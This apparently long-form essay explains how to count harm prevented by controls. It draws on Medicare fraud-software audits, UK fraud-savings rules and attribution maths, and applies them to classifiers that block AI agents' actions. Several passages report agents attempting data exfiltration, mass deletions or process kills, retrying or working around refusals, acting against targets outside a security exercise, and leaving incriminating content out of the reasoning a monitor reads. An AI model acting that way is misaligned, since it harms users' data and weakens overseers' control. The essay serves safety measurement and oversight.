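The example firm's analysts estimated that the classifier avoided between $56,600 and $1,036,600 in costs in one month, and no outsider has checked their work. Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities, made a similar claim on a much larger scale, and government auditors reviewed it for three years.

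### Three audits of Medicare's fraud software

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched its Fraud Prevention System in June 2011. The software looks for suspicious billing patterns and sends leads to outside contractors, who investigate. CMS may then withhold a provider's payments, demand repayment, refer the case to law enforcement or bar the provider from billing Medicare. Congress had set aside $100 million for the work and required the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to certify, for each of the first three years, that CMS had estimated the savings reasonably.

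The HHS Office of Inspector General could not tell whether CMS's savings figures for the first year, which ended in June 2012, were accurate. *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies* describes missing amounts, inconsistent data and some invalid assumptions. For example, when CMS barred a provider, it based the projected savings on the provider's claims from the previous year, without allowing for the legitimate ones.

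CMS then developed *adjustment factors*, which use past cases to reduce each kind of claimed saving to the part that Medicare can expect to keep. Two audits by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* (2014) for the second year and *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) for the third, start from what the contractors reported and reduce it in two steps.

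| | Year two (October 2012 to September 2013) | Year three (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings the contractors reported | $299.2 million | $586 million |
| Savings the auditors accepted as linked to the software | $210.7 million | $454.0 million |
| Savings left after the adjustment factors | $54.2 million | $133.2 million |
| Cost of the system | $40.5 million | $46.9 million |
| Return per dollar before adjustment | $5.20 | $9.68 |
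| Return per dollar after adjustment | $1.34 | $2.84 |

*Fraud Prevention System* (2014), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' own second-year report, put the amount "identified or prevented" at more than $210.7 million. That phrase covers both money Medicare never paid out and money it had already paid and hoped to recover.

The programme probably still paid for itself. The auditors certified $187 million over the two years, more than the roughly $144 million CMS reported spending on the system from July 2011 to the end of 2014. But a return of $2.84 per dollar makes a much weaker case for expansion than a return of $9.68.

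### Where the Medicare money went

The adjustment factors removed very different shares of each kind of saving. This table adds the two years together.

| What CMS did | Savings before adjustment | Savings after adjustment | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a provider's payments in escrow | $12.1 million | $11.7 million | 96% |
| Rejected claims automatically | $9.1 million | $6.3 million | 70% |
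| Stopped claims for review before payment | $40.8 million | $25.7 million | 63% |
| Barred providers from billing | $216.8 million | $104.4 million | 48% |
| Demanded overpayments back | $170.4 million | $26.6 million | 16% |
| Referred cases to law enforcement | $215.5 million | $12.7 million | 6% |

Estimated savings fell least where CMS still had the money. Savings from claims it stopped before payment fell by more than a third, because some of those claims turned out to be payable (the Medicare equivalent of a false block). Savings from barring a provider fell by about half, because the estimate depends on what the provider would have billed later, and some of that billing would have been legitimate.

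Medicare rarely recovered money it had already paid out. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) found two main reasons: cases often reached the debt collectors late and involved providers who were hard to collect from, and CMS had no standard method for estimating the value of a referral to law enforcement. Each contractor could therefore set its own value, and Medicare could expect to receive about six cents of every dollar.

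An AI agent's blocked payment is like the claims that CMS stopped before payment, because the firm still has the money and can find out fairly quickly whether the payment was proper. Blocking a leak of customer data is more like barring a provider, because the estimate of avoided harm depends on predicting what other people would have done afterwards. If a firm adds the two estimates together, the one for the leak will probably shrink more under audit.

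### Savings that belonged to somebody else

The earlier reduction, from $299.2 million to $210.7 million in year two, came from checking whether the software had contributed to each action. In one case, the software flagged a provider, but the contractor did not open an investigation at the time. It opened one more than a year later, in July 2012, after a patient complained about false claims. The contractor had credited the software, although it told the auditors there was no evidence that the software's lead had influenced the 2012 investigation.

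CMS disputed some of these decisions. It defended a case worth more than $3 million, arguing that a new lead had prompted an interview with the provider. The contractor told the auditors in writing that it had already been investigating and that the lead had made no difference. In a case from the third year, a contractor was already taking action against a provider when an analyst found a lead about that provider and added it to the file. The contractor then reported the whole $981,000 as savings from the software.

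Even the certified totals are generous. In one investigation, the software flagged two suspicious providers in addition to those that other sources had found. The resulting action was worth $16 million before adjustment. The auditors could not divide that sum among the sources, so they credited all of it to the software. Of the $133.2 million certified for year three, $47.4 million came from investigations already under way to which a lead had contributed. Excluding that money lowers the return from $2.84 to about $1.83 per dollar. The true figure is probably between the two, since a lead that speeds up an investigation by two months saves two months of improper payments.

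CMS agreed to give its contractors better instructions but rejected the auditors' preference for the smaller total. It argued that the software is meant to identify suspicious providers, and that recovering the money depends on many other processes. That is a reasonable way to judge how well the software detects fraud. But CMS also said it would decide whether to expand the system mainly on the unadjusted savings, and the auditors were surely right to object to that, because money that is never recovered can't pay for more software.

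By 2019 the auditors found that CMS had stopped including adjusted savings in its reports on the system's performance. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS data analytics software accounts for 22% of fraud investigations* reports that officials credited the system with $1.5 billion in savings since its launch. If that total was also unadjusted, and if adjusted savings were 28% of it, as in years two and three, the system saved closer to $420 million.

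### The UK's rules for counting prevented fraud

According to the *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24*, British government departments have had to get their methods checked before reporting any estimated or modelled saving since 2022/23. The checks are done by a Prevention Panel of independent experts, which meets quarterly. This requirement made old and new figures so hard to compare that the government left prevented fraud out of its chart for 2019/20 to 2023/24.

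The *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026) sets out the method. An international forum of public-sector fraud bodies issued it with the British and Australian authorities as non-binding guidance. The second column applies the framework's main rules to the example firm.

| Rule | What the example firm would do |
|---|---|
| Establish a baseline rate of fraud and error | Estimate how often its agents caused harm before the classifier arrived |
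| Predict what would have happened without the new control | Allow for backups, other controls and changes in the agents' work |
| Estimate the effect on each cause separately | Claim nothing for harms the classifier can't recognise |
| Stop claiming after a set period, normally no more than two years | Drop or re-estimate the saving from a blocked leak, instead of claiming it every year |
| Have independent experts approve the method | Ask someone outside the classifier's team |
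| Measure again once the control is working | Compare actual losses with the forecast |

In this framework, the "baseline" is the measured starting rate of fraud, and the "counterfactual" is the prediction built on it. The limit is two years because guesses about people's behaviour quickly become unreliable. A department that stops a false benefit claim may reasonably assume that the claimant would have kept collecting for some months, but not for decades.

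One case in the framework shows why the starting rate must be chosen carefully. A British grant scheme reported minimal fraud and error in its first year. In the second year, officials began to check identities, property ownership and whether contractors had installed what they charged for. The results implied that 55% of spending had been lost to fraud and error before the checks began. After a year the rate had fallen to 2%, and the department counted £422 million in savings from prevention and detection. If it had used the first year's reports as its baseline, the checks would have appeared to cause fraud. An AI agent's clean record from before it was monitored may be just as misleading as a baseline.

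The framework also includes an invented scheme that subsidises green homes and would lose $117.3 million to fraud and error over five years. A digital claim form is expected to prevent 72% of the losses from the middle of year two, saving $62.3 million. The framework then applies a compliance team's expected 50% recovery rate only to the remaining losses, which gives $27.5 million. Applying that rate to the original losses would give $58.7 million and bring the total claimed savings to $120.9 million, more than the scheme would have lost.

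The same example also shows why outside review matters. It lists the compliance team's cost as $8 million in one table but $6 million in the table that combines both measures. The combined return, printed as 7 to 1, should be about 6 to 1.

Headline totals can still combine savings that are known with very different degrees of certainty. *Counter-fraud function delivers £7.5bn savings across public sector* (Markson, 2026) reports a British total of £7.53 billion for 2024-25 from prevention and recovery together. Readers need the two figures separately because recovered money has been received, while prevented fraud is an estimate even when a panel has approved the method.

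### Dividing one loss among several controls

Suppose the example firm has three controls that fail independently, and each alone would stop 90% of a certain loss. If each team reports what its control would stop alone, the teams claim a total of 270% of the loss. Together the controls stop 99.9%, because all three fail only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Removing any one of them would lower that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, because the other two would still stop 99%.

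All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and using one in place of another leads to errors. The table shows the share of the loss that each method assigns to each control when actions reach the controls in order.

| Method | First control | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each would stop alone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 270% |
| Credit to the last barrier the action met | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
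| Marginal effect (what removing it would lose) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Shapley share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 99.9% |

*Crediting the last barrier* means giving the whole saving to the control that refused the action, as a denial log does. This shows which control refused each action, and therefore whose denials need reviewing, and the credits never add up to more than the total saving. But the result depends on the order of the controls. If the firm moves the third control to the front, that control's credit rises from 0.9% to 90%, although the control hasn't changed.

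The *marginal effect* is the right figure for deciding whether to keep a control or buy another, but it applies to only one change at a time. A manager who cancelled all three controls because each prevented only 0.9% of the loss would allow 99.9% of it to occur. The first cancellation allows 0.9% of the loss, the second another 9% and the third another 90%, so the firm has to recalculate after each one.

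The *Shapley share*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages a control's marginal effect over every order in which the firm could have added the controls. If *v*(*S*) is the share of the loss that a set of controls *S* prevents, and *n* is the number of controls, the share for control *i* is:

Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of controls in it. With three controls there are six possible orders. Each control comes first in two of them and adds 90%, second in two and adds 9%, and third in two and adds 0.9%, so its average contribution is 33.3%. Shapley shares add up to what the controls achieve together, so they are suitable for dividing a bonus or a bill among teams.

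Totals of prevented harm are unsuitable for deciding which controls to buy. Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 a month without controls. A classifier alone would stop 80% of that loss, and a mail filter alone would stop 50%. If the two work independently, together they stop 90%, so adding the filter to the classifier saves only another $10,000 a month.

| Invented figures, per month | Classifier | Mail filter | Sum |
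|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Marginal effect | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Shapley share | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

If the mail filter costs $15,000 a month, it looks like a bargain when judged by its own total of prevented harm, and still worthwhile when judged by its Shapley share. But a firm that already has the classifier would be spending $15,000 on the filter to save $10,000.

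Real controls seldom fail independently. In one example from the framework, two measures that would each cut fraud by 10% cut it by only 15% together. Independent measures would have cut it by 19%, so these two must partly catch the same cases. In the extreme case, if the three 90% controls all miss the same tenth of the loss, together they stop only 90%, and the firm could remove any two without increasing its losses.

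In Anthropic's study of human approvers, adding the commands blocked by the classifier to those blocked by the testers gives 1,080, which is 27 more than the study contained, because both caught many of the same commands. The last-barrier method would have credited the testers with six commands if the classifier had gone first, and with 143 if the testers had gone first.

A firm can't measure this overlap from an ordinary log of denials, because the actions one control refuses never reach later controls. It has to test every control on the same commands without running them, as Anthropic did. CMS lacked comparable records even within a single system. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* found that CMS could not trace savings to the individual models in the fraud software, so it could hardly tell which models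 to improve or retire.

### Paying people for a larger number

People who total prevented harm make dozens of small choices, and a reward can influence all of them. A team that earns a bonus for denials can make its classifier stricter, even if nearly all the extra denials are false blocks. If the bonus depends on confirmed harmful actions, the team can count retries separately, which turns 40 episodes into 83. If it depends on severity, the team can grade each case by the worst thing that might have happened.

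The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose a vendor counts two denials for each of the firm's 36 everyday episodes and doubles both the chance of harm and the assumed loss. It could probably defend each choice in a meeting, but together they would raise the total eightfold, from $21,600 to $172,800.

The framework warns that reports of savings are open to manipulation, "especially when linked to a reward, such as increased funding", and that financial targets may push staff towards easy wins and away from harder, more important work. It recommends using several measures and not tying a team's budget to any single one. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which repeatedly recommends using savings figures to win more money for fraud prevention. A department can separate the people who calculate the figure from the people who spend the budget, but the incentive to inflate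 the figure remains as long as the department uses it in funding requests.

The Medicare audits document inflated claims, though they don't show that anyone inflated them for a reward. The auditors blamed unclear instructions. After the second-year audit, CMS told contractors to describe how a lead had "corroborated, augmented, and/or expedited" an investigation. Contractors who said the software had *initiated* an action didn't have to explain further, so the strongest claim needed the least evidence. Some contractors kept crediting the software for actions it had not influenced. The auditors rejected about 30% of the reported savings in year two and 23% in year three, when the total still included $132 million that should not have been counted.

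If vague wording can cause that much error, a firm that adds a bonus should expect more. CMS had a more obvious stake in the result because it was deciding whether to expand a system it had built. It chose the larger of two totals, perhaps sincerely, after the auditors had explained that total's flaws.

Rewarding a *low* count causes the opposite problem, as with California's ranking of self-driving cars. If the example firm praised teams for few blocked actions, the teams could loosen the classifier or route risky work around it. The firm's total of prevented harm would then be too low, and its agents would be more dangerous.

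### Prevented harm that nobody counts

CMS also defended its larger total by pointing to a "sentinel effect", meaning that providers behave better when they know they are being watched. The effect is plausible, and the savings from it would not appear in any investigator's file, but CMS gave no estimate of them. For deterrence to justify the unadjusted total in year two, it would have had to save $156.5 million, nearly three times what the auditors certified.

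Deterrence can be measured in principle. According to the framework, a common approach is to compare spending after an enforcement action with an estimate of what spending would have been without it. Spending can fall for other reasons, so the comparison is more convincing if it includes a group that faced no enforcement. The researcher also has to check whether the fraud merely moved to another programme.

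A denial can change what an AI agent does next, even though the agent doesn't fear being caught as a dishonest doctor might. In Anthropic's replays, denials usually had this effect on Opus 4.7. One logged denial may therefore have prevented several later actions that the agent never proposed. People who plant hidden instructions on web pages can be deterred in the ordinary sense, and may stop targeting a firm whose agents never follow those instructions.

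Some blocks also leave no useful record. If an agent tries to send a file to an outside server and the firewall drops the connection, the log may show only a network error. An expired password can stop a deletion without anyone noticing that the deletion would have been harmful. The example firm counts only its classifier's denials, so its total of 83 prevented harmful actions excludes those stopped by other barriers. The firm could search its error logs for such cases, but it would need to credit them to the barrier that worked rather than to the classifier.

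Prevention at the design stage is even harder to see. The framework's term for it is "primordial prevention", which means building a programme so that fraud can't easily happen. If the firm removes its agents' permission to delete backups, they may stop trying, and the number of blocked deletions would then fall to zero. The change could be worth more than all the classifier's denials to date, yet the classifier would look less useful on the dashboard.

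A lesson can also prevent harm at other firms. The classifier in auto mode checks where code is going, which addresses cases like the attempt to publish an internal report. Every customer who uses auto mode benefits from this check, but Anthropic's tally of its own near misses would include only the original attempt. Similarly, an airline that avoids an accident because of another pilot's report to NASA will probably never know it.

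Adding up the marginal effects of several controls can make the total too low. Each team should report its control's marginal effect when the firm is deciding whether to keep that control. But if the three teams in the earlier example all do this, their figures add up to only 2.7% of the loss, even though the controls together prevent almost all of it. The firm needs a separate estimate of the controls' combined effect.

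Time limits on claiming savings have a similar effect. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had an identity check that saved £140 million a year. In 2022/23 the check became part of ordinary business, and the department stopped crediting the saving to its counter-fraud work. This keeps the fraud team from claiming the same saving forever, but the check presumably still stops false claims. The framework therefore recommends estimating a control's "enduring value" separately, so that a later manager looking for cuts can see what removing it would cost.

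## Reading and publishing a claim about prevented harm

When a company announces that its control stopped an agent from deleting a live database, the announcement shows both that the control worked once and that the agent attempted the deletion. Companies usually mean such announcements as good news, but the attempt is bad news if nobody expected it. Whether the announcement should raise or lower confidence in the whole system depends on what people knew beforehand about the agent and the control.

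### What a single block implies

Let *a* be the chance that an agent attempts something harmful during a task. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those attempts that the control stops (one minus the miss rate). The chance of a block is then *ac*, and the chance that harm gets through is *a*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the example firm gives its agents a new kind of task. Staff think it equally likely that the agents attempt harm in 1% or 20% of these tasks, and equally likely that the classifier catches 50% or 90% of attempts. The classifier then blocks a harmful action in the first task. All the figures are invented.

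| Attempt rate | Catch rate | Belief before | Chance of a block | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 25% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 90% | 25% | 18% | 61% |

The four beliefs were equal at the start, so each final belief is that row's chance of a block divided by the sum of all four. Staff are now 64% sure that the classifier is the better one and 95% sure that the agents attempt harm often, both up from 50%. The estimated chance that harm gets through on the next task rises from 3.15% to 4.64%, even though the classifier worked correctly.

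If a tester had planted the harmful command, staff would have learned nothing from the block about how often agents attempt harm on their own. But their confidence in the classifier would have risen to the same 64%, and the estimated chance of harm on the next task would have fallen to 2.55%.

If the firm's beliefs about the two rates are independent, a block multiplies the expected attempt rate by 1 + (*s*/*μ*)², where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the firm's estimate of that rate. It also multiplies the expected miss rate by 1 − *v*/[*k*(1 − *k*)], where *k* and *v* are the mean and variance of the firm's estimate of the catch rate. In the example, the two factors are 1.82 and 0.81, and their product is 1.47, so the expected harm rises by 47%. For a firm that already knows its attempt rate well, *s* is close to zero, and a block slightly lowers the expected harm. After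 a month with 83 prevented harmful actions, the 84th hardly changes either estimate.

A period with no blocks is also ambiguous. If the first 20 tasks had produced no block, staff would be only 7% sure that the agents attempt harm often, and the estimated chance of harm on the next task would fall to 0.95%. Their confidence in the classifier would also fall, to 45%. If the agents were in fact attempting harm often, there would be an 87% chance that the classifier was poor. Staff can test the classifier with planted commands.

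The calculation assumes that each block ends the attempt, but an agent may keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this in which each run began just after Codex's reviewing model had refused an action. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command, while Astra never did. In a second test, the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the environment, and Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI notes that the second test mostly covers low-stakes situations. Even so, a firm that reports a block should say how the episode ended.

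### How people respond to near misses

Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suggest that people take too much comfort from near misses. In one, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe dust storm was likely. Driving through a storm carried a 40% chance of wheel failure. Half the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others, according to a 2011 summary by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen in *Harvard Business Review*.

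Some of that difference could be reasonable. If the 40% were correct, a rover would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so three safe trips would be modest evidence that storms are less dangerous than forecast. But according to the summary, both groups still put the risk at 40%. The earlier escapes seem to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

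Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested whether the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Their scenarios included evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. The effect disappeared, and participants took more precautions, when details of the event made it look like a disaster that almost happened.

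Later studies found similar patterns in other settings. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who learned of a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, including people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that US airlines from 1990 to 2007 improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. These studies extend the original idea rather than repeat the experiments, and they come from overlapping teams, so they provide weaker support than an independent replication would.

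The results may not transfer fully to blocked actions. The rover survived by luck, whereas a classifier that stops a command has shown some ability to do so again, which justifies a little more confidence in it. But managers may mistake a list of blocked actions for a list of prevented disasters and give the agents wider permissions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence supports. They argue that routine success can widen the gap, while severe failures are too rare to close it. Their perspective paper presents no new data, but the argument fits the rover result.

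The example firm could describe its worst episode in two ways, both true:

- The classifier prevented an agent from emailing the customer table to an outsider.
- An agent with permission to email anyone tried to send 38,000 customer records to an outsider, and no other safeguard would have stopped the message.

The second description gives an engineer a reason to remove the permission. A team asking for a larger safety budget would also prefer it, and similar wording would exaggerate the harm from a deletion that backups would have reversed by morning. The description should therefore name the remaining barriers, whether they make the incident look more or less serious.

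### A form for an honest statement

The table shows a statement that the example firm could publish. All its entries are invented.

| Item | The example firm's statement |
|---|---|
| Period and scope | One month; agents that handle code, customer records and payments; one classifier version throughout |
| Actions reviewed | 100,000; permission rules let another 300,000 run without review |
| Denials | 483 |
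| Prevented harmful actions | 83, in 40 episodes; between 68 and 96, depending on disputed cases |
| False blocks | About 400 |
| Known misses | 10, all found by a second monitor |
| Estimated misses | About 17 including the known ones, and possibly many more; a clean random audit of 2,000 allowed actions rules out only totals above about 149 |
| Baseline | No control in the classifier's place; other safeguards unchanged |
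| Severity of the 40 episodes | 30 minor, 9 major, 1 catastrophic |
| Avoided cost | $56,600 to $1,036,600; $36,600 without the worst episode |
| Cost of the control | $9,000, of which $4,000 is staff time lost to false blocks |
| Reviewers | Two employees from outside the classifier's team, judging separately; a third settled disputes; no outside audit |
| What would change the figures | A better estimate of the chance that the emailed customer table would have caused a $20 million loss; a larger audit of allowed actions; a human approver as the baseline, which lowers the bottom of the cost range to about $48,000 |
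| Withheld | Customers' names; the kinds of action the classifier misses most often |

The reviewers agreed that 68 denials had stopped harmful actions and disagreed about another 28, which gives a range of 68 to 96. The third reviewer judged 15 of the 28 disputed actions harmful, bringing the count to 83. Publishing the range takes no extra work and shows readers how much of the count depends on one person's opinion.

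Known and estimated misses need separate lines because a firm that searches harder will find more misses. If readers saw only known misses, a firm that never looked would appear to have a perfect control.

Someone should also recheck a sample of the false blocks. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If 5% of the example firm's 400 false blocks had actually stopped harmful actions, the number of prevented harmful actions would rise from 83 to 103.

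The firm should date the statement and correct it when new information arrives. Anthropic, for example, had to raise its count of break-ins during security evaluations from three to four.

A smaller firm with no sound basis for a cost range can write "not estimated" on that line without weakening the rest of the statement. The example firm's headline could be "In one month our classifier stopped 83 harmful actions, refused about 400 harmless ones and missed at least 10." This is less impressive than a claim of a million dollars saved, but readers can check it against the full statement.

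### What the laboratories have published

No publication in this table comes close to filling in the form, although some of them had other purposes.

| Publication | Actions or tasks | Blocks or flags | How many were correct | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three prevented cases | Not given | 3 selected cases | All 3, by Anthropic's account | Measured only in separate tests |
| Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of Codex | 10,000 actions, 720 of them reviewed | 7 denials | Not given | Measured only on synthetic cases |
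| OpenAI's simulation of Astra | 54,218 tasks | 34 flags at severity 3 or above | Not given | Not given for these tasks |
| OpenAI's replay of a long-running model | "A small set" of environments | "Considerably more" than before | Not given | Some, all judged low-severity |
| Google's analysis of coding agents | 1 million tasks | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's three cases show that the classifier can stop seriously harmful attempts in ordinary work, but not how often it does. Each of the other figures in the post comes from a different population, so a reader can't combine them with the cases into one claim. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, but noted that the data in the post are specifically for Claude Code.

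OpenAI has published a snapshot that includes the total number of actions as well as the number denied. In this illustration of Codex's use inside the company, from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a sandbox without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewing model, human approvers would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three, so the snapshot is good evidence that the model saves people time.

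The reviewer's seven denials among 720 actions are much weaker evidence of prevented harm. In a separate sample of actions that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. If it denied the same 0.9% here, that would be six or seven actions, so users might have allowed all seven that it denied. The denials could still have been correct, because people also approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. OpenAI could settle the question by having people grade a larger sample of denials.

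OpenAI's simulation of Astra concerns the other unknown, the attempt rate. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and Sol write a new one. Another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor then graded each new turn from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 grades of 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received a 4.

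These are flags on simulated behaviour, so no control prevented anything. They are still useful for comparing the models, because both faced the same tasks. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 69%, if the flags are independent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the report, says only that Astra received "roughly half as many flags". That is accurate, but without the two counts readers can't work out how uncertain the comparison is.

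A fall in flags can also mean that the monitor catches less. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol. A real improvement seems more likely, because Astra also did better in tests that counted unwanted outcomes. In simulated workplaces designed to cause mistakes, Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

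Astra's low flag rate (34 flags, or 0.063% of tasks) applies only to coding work of this kind. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute put it in simulations of difficult security challenges. The number fell to two in 500 once the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ.

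SecurityBrief New Zealand reported roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitoring of real use. That figure can't be used as a count of prevented harmful actions, because the monitor reads the agents' work only after they have done it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a claim about prevention without giving numbers. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods after it took unwanted actions. The company then added safeguards and replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. The replay gives some support for the decision to restore limited access. But the test favoured the new safeguards because OpenAI had built them in response to these failures, and the company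 notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same actions.

One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its pod. It timed out before it ran. The harm might have been minor on a single pod, but only luck prevented it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the incident.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), a post from Google, reports that the company analysed a million coding-agent tasks and that most flagged events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not adversarial intent. Google tracks three measures: coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour it catches) and time to response. Coverage and recall would fill two of the most important gaps in the form, but the post gives no values. It also doesn't give the number of flags, so "most" could mean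 six out of ten or 6,000 out of 10,000.

Anthropic made a broader claim in August 2026, when it wrote that its quality checks on training environments "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents". To see what might happen without such checks, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its task. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

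The experiment gives the claim a baseline, which few claims about prevention have. But all 80 of the experiment's environments were defective, while a review that spring flagged just over 10% of the environments in Anthropic's production training. Production training without the checks would therefore presumably have done less damage than the experiment did. "May have prevented" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows, and Anthropic does not give a number of prevented incidents.

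### What a company can reasonably withhold

A list of the actions a classifier misses most often would help an attacker choose what to try, and descriptions of blocked leaks can expose the protected data. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sensibly describes some weaknesses in the company's monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search results and future models' training data.

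Security concerns do not justify leaving out the period covered, the number of denials or the share of denials that people confirmed as correct, because these figures would help an attacker very little. A company that does not want competitors to know how much work its agents do can publish rounded totals. If it published only percentages, readers could not tell how few cases they were based on.

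An outside reviewer can reduce how much readers have to trust the company about the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gives the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A company could let a reviewer read its full record of blocked actions and publish a similar statement with the form.

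Companies that disclose more can also look worse. Nearly half the cases in METR's catalogue came from Anthropic's own reports, perhaps more because Anthropic is willing to publish them than because of how its agents behave. A customer choosing between suppliers would learn more by asking each to fill in the same form for the same month.
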